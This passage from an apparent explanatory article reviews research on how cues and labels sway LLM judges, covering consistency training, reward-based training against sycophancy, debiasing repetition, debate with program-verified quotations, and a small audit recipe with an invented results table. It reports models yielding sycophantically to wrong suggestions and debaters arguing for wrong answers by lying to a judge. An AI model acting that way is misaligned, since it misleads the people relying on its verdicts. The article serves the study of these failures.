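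Alternatively, the model can judge the content first, then see the label and revise its answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues used this order with news sites, and the size of the revisions only moderately matched the models' own ratings of the sites. Judging first therefore doesn't ensure that the model gives the label the right weight. But comparing the two answers shows how far the label moved the model, which a single verdict can't show.

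The same distinction matters for people who check a model's work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a doctor reviewed some items with the machine's verdict on screen and others without it. The study counts only the answers given without the verdict as blinded measurements, and treats the rest as endorsements.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

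Consistency training uses the model's own uninfluenced answers as the target. In its simplest form, the model answers a question, the developer adds a cue such as "I like answer A", and finetuning teaches the model to give its original answer despite the cue. This requires a version of the prompt without the cue, but no answer key. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) found that training against one bias also reduced eight others.

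Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied consistency training to models including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models resisted a user's wrong suggestion more often, and their accuracy on general-knowledge questions did not fall. A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its words reduced sycophancy about as much. But the sycophancy tests used only wrong suggestions.

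*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) covers both correct and wrong cues. The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four versions of consistency training. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue on more than half of the questions they otherwise got wrong. Training reduced how often they followed correct and wrong cues by about the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

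Consistency training usually teaches a model to repeat its original answer even when that answer is wrong and the cue is right. When Gupta and colleagues corrected the training targets in such cases, the model also became less resistant to wrong cues.

In training, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. Varying the cue's position in training made the simplest method work at the end too, but in Llama it halved the method's effect when the cue came before the question. A developer who tests only the trained position could greatly overestimate the protection.

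The method also preserves faults in the original answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that the method made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Other ways of suppressing sycophancy often have the same drawback as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, report that reducing a model's tendency to yield to unsupported pressure often made it worse at responding to real evidence. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, which may be why they are hard to separate.

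### Rewarding correct answers instead

Wang and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which lets a model try different answers and rewards the better ones. The training prompts claimed that most people preferred one of two options, and the claim was right exactly half the time. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer. When the claim was wrong, the model earned another 0.5 for resisting it and lost 0.5 for following it. When the claim was right, the model lost 0.3 for a wrong answer but got no bonus for agreeing.

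| Qwen3-4B | No claim | Correct claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| After training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

Training reduced the accuracy lost to a wrong claim from 6.9 points to 1.1, while a correct claim still raised accuracy by about 7 points. Part of the overall improvement came from better performance on the questions themselves. The exact differences are uncertain because the test had only 432 questions.

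The balance between correct and wrong claims mattered. Training the model only on wrong claims lowered the share of answers it kept after a correct claim from 90% to 71%. It had apparently learned to oppose the majority.

Surprisingly, correct claims still helped the trained model. Claims in training were right half the time, so with two options they carried no information, and the best policy would have been to ignore them. Perhaps a claim prompts the trained model to recheck an option, and rechecking helps more when the option is correct. For labels that are right 90% of the time, a more suitable training set would vary the labels' reliability and tell the model how reliable they are.

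### Removing the effect of repetition

Training can be more selective when it targets something that really is irrelevant, such as repetition of the same text. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to be less influenced by repeated claims. They showed a frozen copy of the model two conflicting tables with their sources, and showed the copy being trained the same tables with one of them repeated. Training moved the second copy's answers towards those of the frozen copy. It also penalised changes to the second copy's answers when nothing was repeated.

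They then prompted the model to consider credibility and tested it on government and social media sources, which were absent from the training data. When a table with no source appeared twice against one from a government agency, the effect of the repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency (21.5 points instead of 29.6). In the comparison with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for the agency grew.

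The remaining risk is that the model also discounts independent sources that agree. After training, there was less difference between its reactions to two users with separate tables and to two users named on one table. That is an improvement only if the users copied each other. Schuster and colleagues tested the training on only one small model, using invented facts.

### Labels that a program can check

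Developers can give a model reliable labels instead of changing the model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. A program checked their quotations against the story and marked exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified. The judge's prompt included an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

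The mark is reliable because it depends on comparing text, not on anyone's opinion. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the answers. They did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, since a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

A verified quotation can still mislead, because the mark shows only that the words are in the story. The quotation may not support the answer, and the debater may have left out a more important passage. When people had only one adviser, 74% of their wrong judgments involved failing to draw out the key evidence from a misleading adviser. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing passage, but in 67% of wrong judgments the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction.

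The approach suits claims that a program can check, such as whether a journal has retracted a paper or whether a calculation is correct. For a label such as "misleading", someone still has to measure how often it is right.

### A small audit

Anyone who uses a model judge can test it on their own prompts:

1. Save the complete prompts from the live system and list everything in them besides the content, such as names, flags and earlier scores.
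2. Collect 100 texts that a careful reader has found to be sound, and plant one clear fault in 50 of them. An impossible confidence interval would do.
3. Submit each text five times in separate conversations: without a label, without a label again, with a meaningless label, with "a reviewer found no fault" and with "a reviewer found a fault". Put each label where the live system puts it.
4. Count the faults caught and the false alarms separately.

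This takes 500 calls. The results might look like this invented example:

| Label | Faults caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 |
| None, repeated | 41 | 5 |
| "Batch K" | 40 | 6 |
| "No fault" | 25 | 2 |
| "Fault" | 46 | 20 |

The judge makes 15 errors without a label (10 missed faults and 5 false alarms). It would make 6 if every label were correct and 45 if every label were wrong. These totals show how reliable the labels must be before it is worth showing them:

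break-even reliability = (errors with wrong labels − errors with none) / (errors with wrong labels − errors with correct labels)

If a judge makes 15 errors per 100 texts without labels, 6 with correct labels and 45 with wrong ones, labels reduce its errors only when they are right more than (45 − 15) / (45 − 6), or about 77%, of the time. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that labels are equally reliable for sound and faulty texts. If the labels are right 90% of the time, the judge would make about 10 errors per 100 texts with them. Copying the labels would also give 10, so the judge would add almost nothing.

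A second test shows whether the judge treats a missing flag as a sign that a text is sound. The judge reviews a batch in which some texts have flags and others contain planted, unflagged faults, then reviews the same batch with every flag removed. If it catches 40% of the planted faults in the first run and 80% in the second, the flags on other texts are making it miss faults. This test matters only if the live system shows the judge several texts at once.

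Small audits detect only large effects. With 50 faults, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Counting changes in both directions also helps, since they can cancel out in the totals. When Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant cues to 4,504 cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points.

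Comparing two models needs more care. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the share of changed answers depends on both how confident a model was in its original answer and how strongly the cue influenced it. Asking for probabilities in every run helps to separate these two effects.

Planted faults also test only for the kinds of fault the auditor thought of. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes low-effort checks for problems such as missing scores and bias, but notes that only independent grading by experts can show whether a judge's scores match expert judgment. Auditors should therefore have experts grade a random sample of live texts, including ones the judge passed, without showing them the flags or the judge's verdicts.
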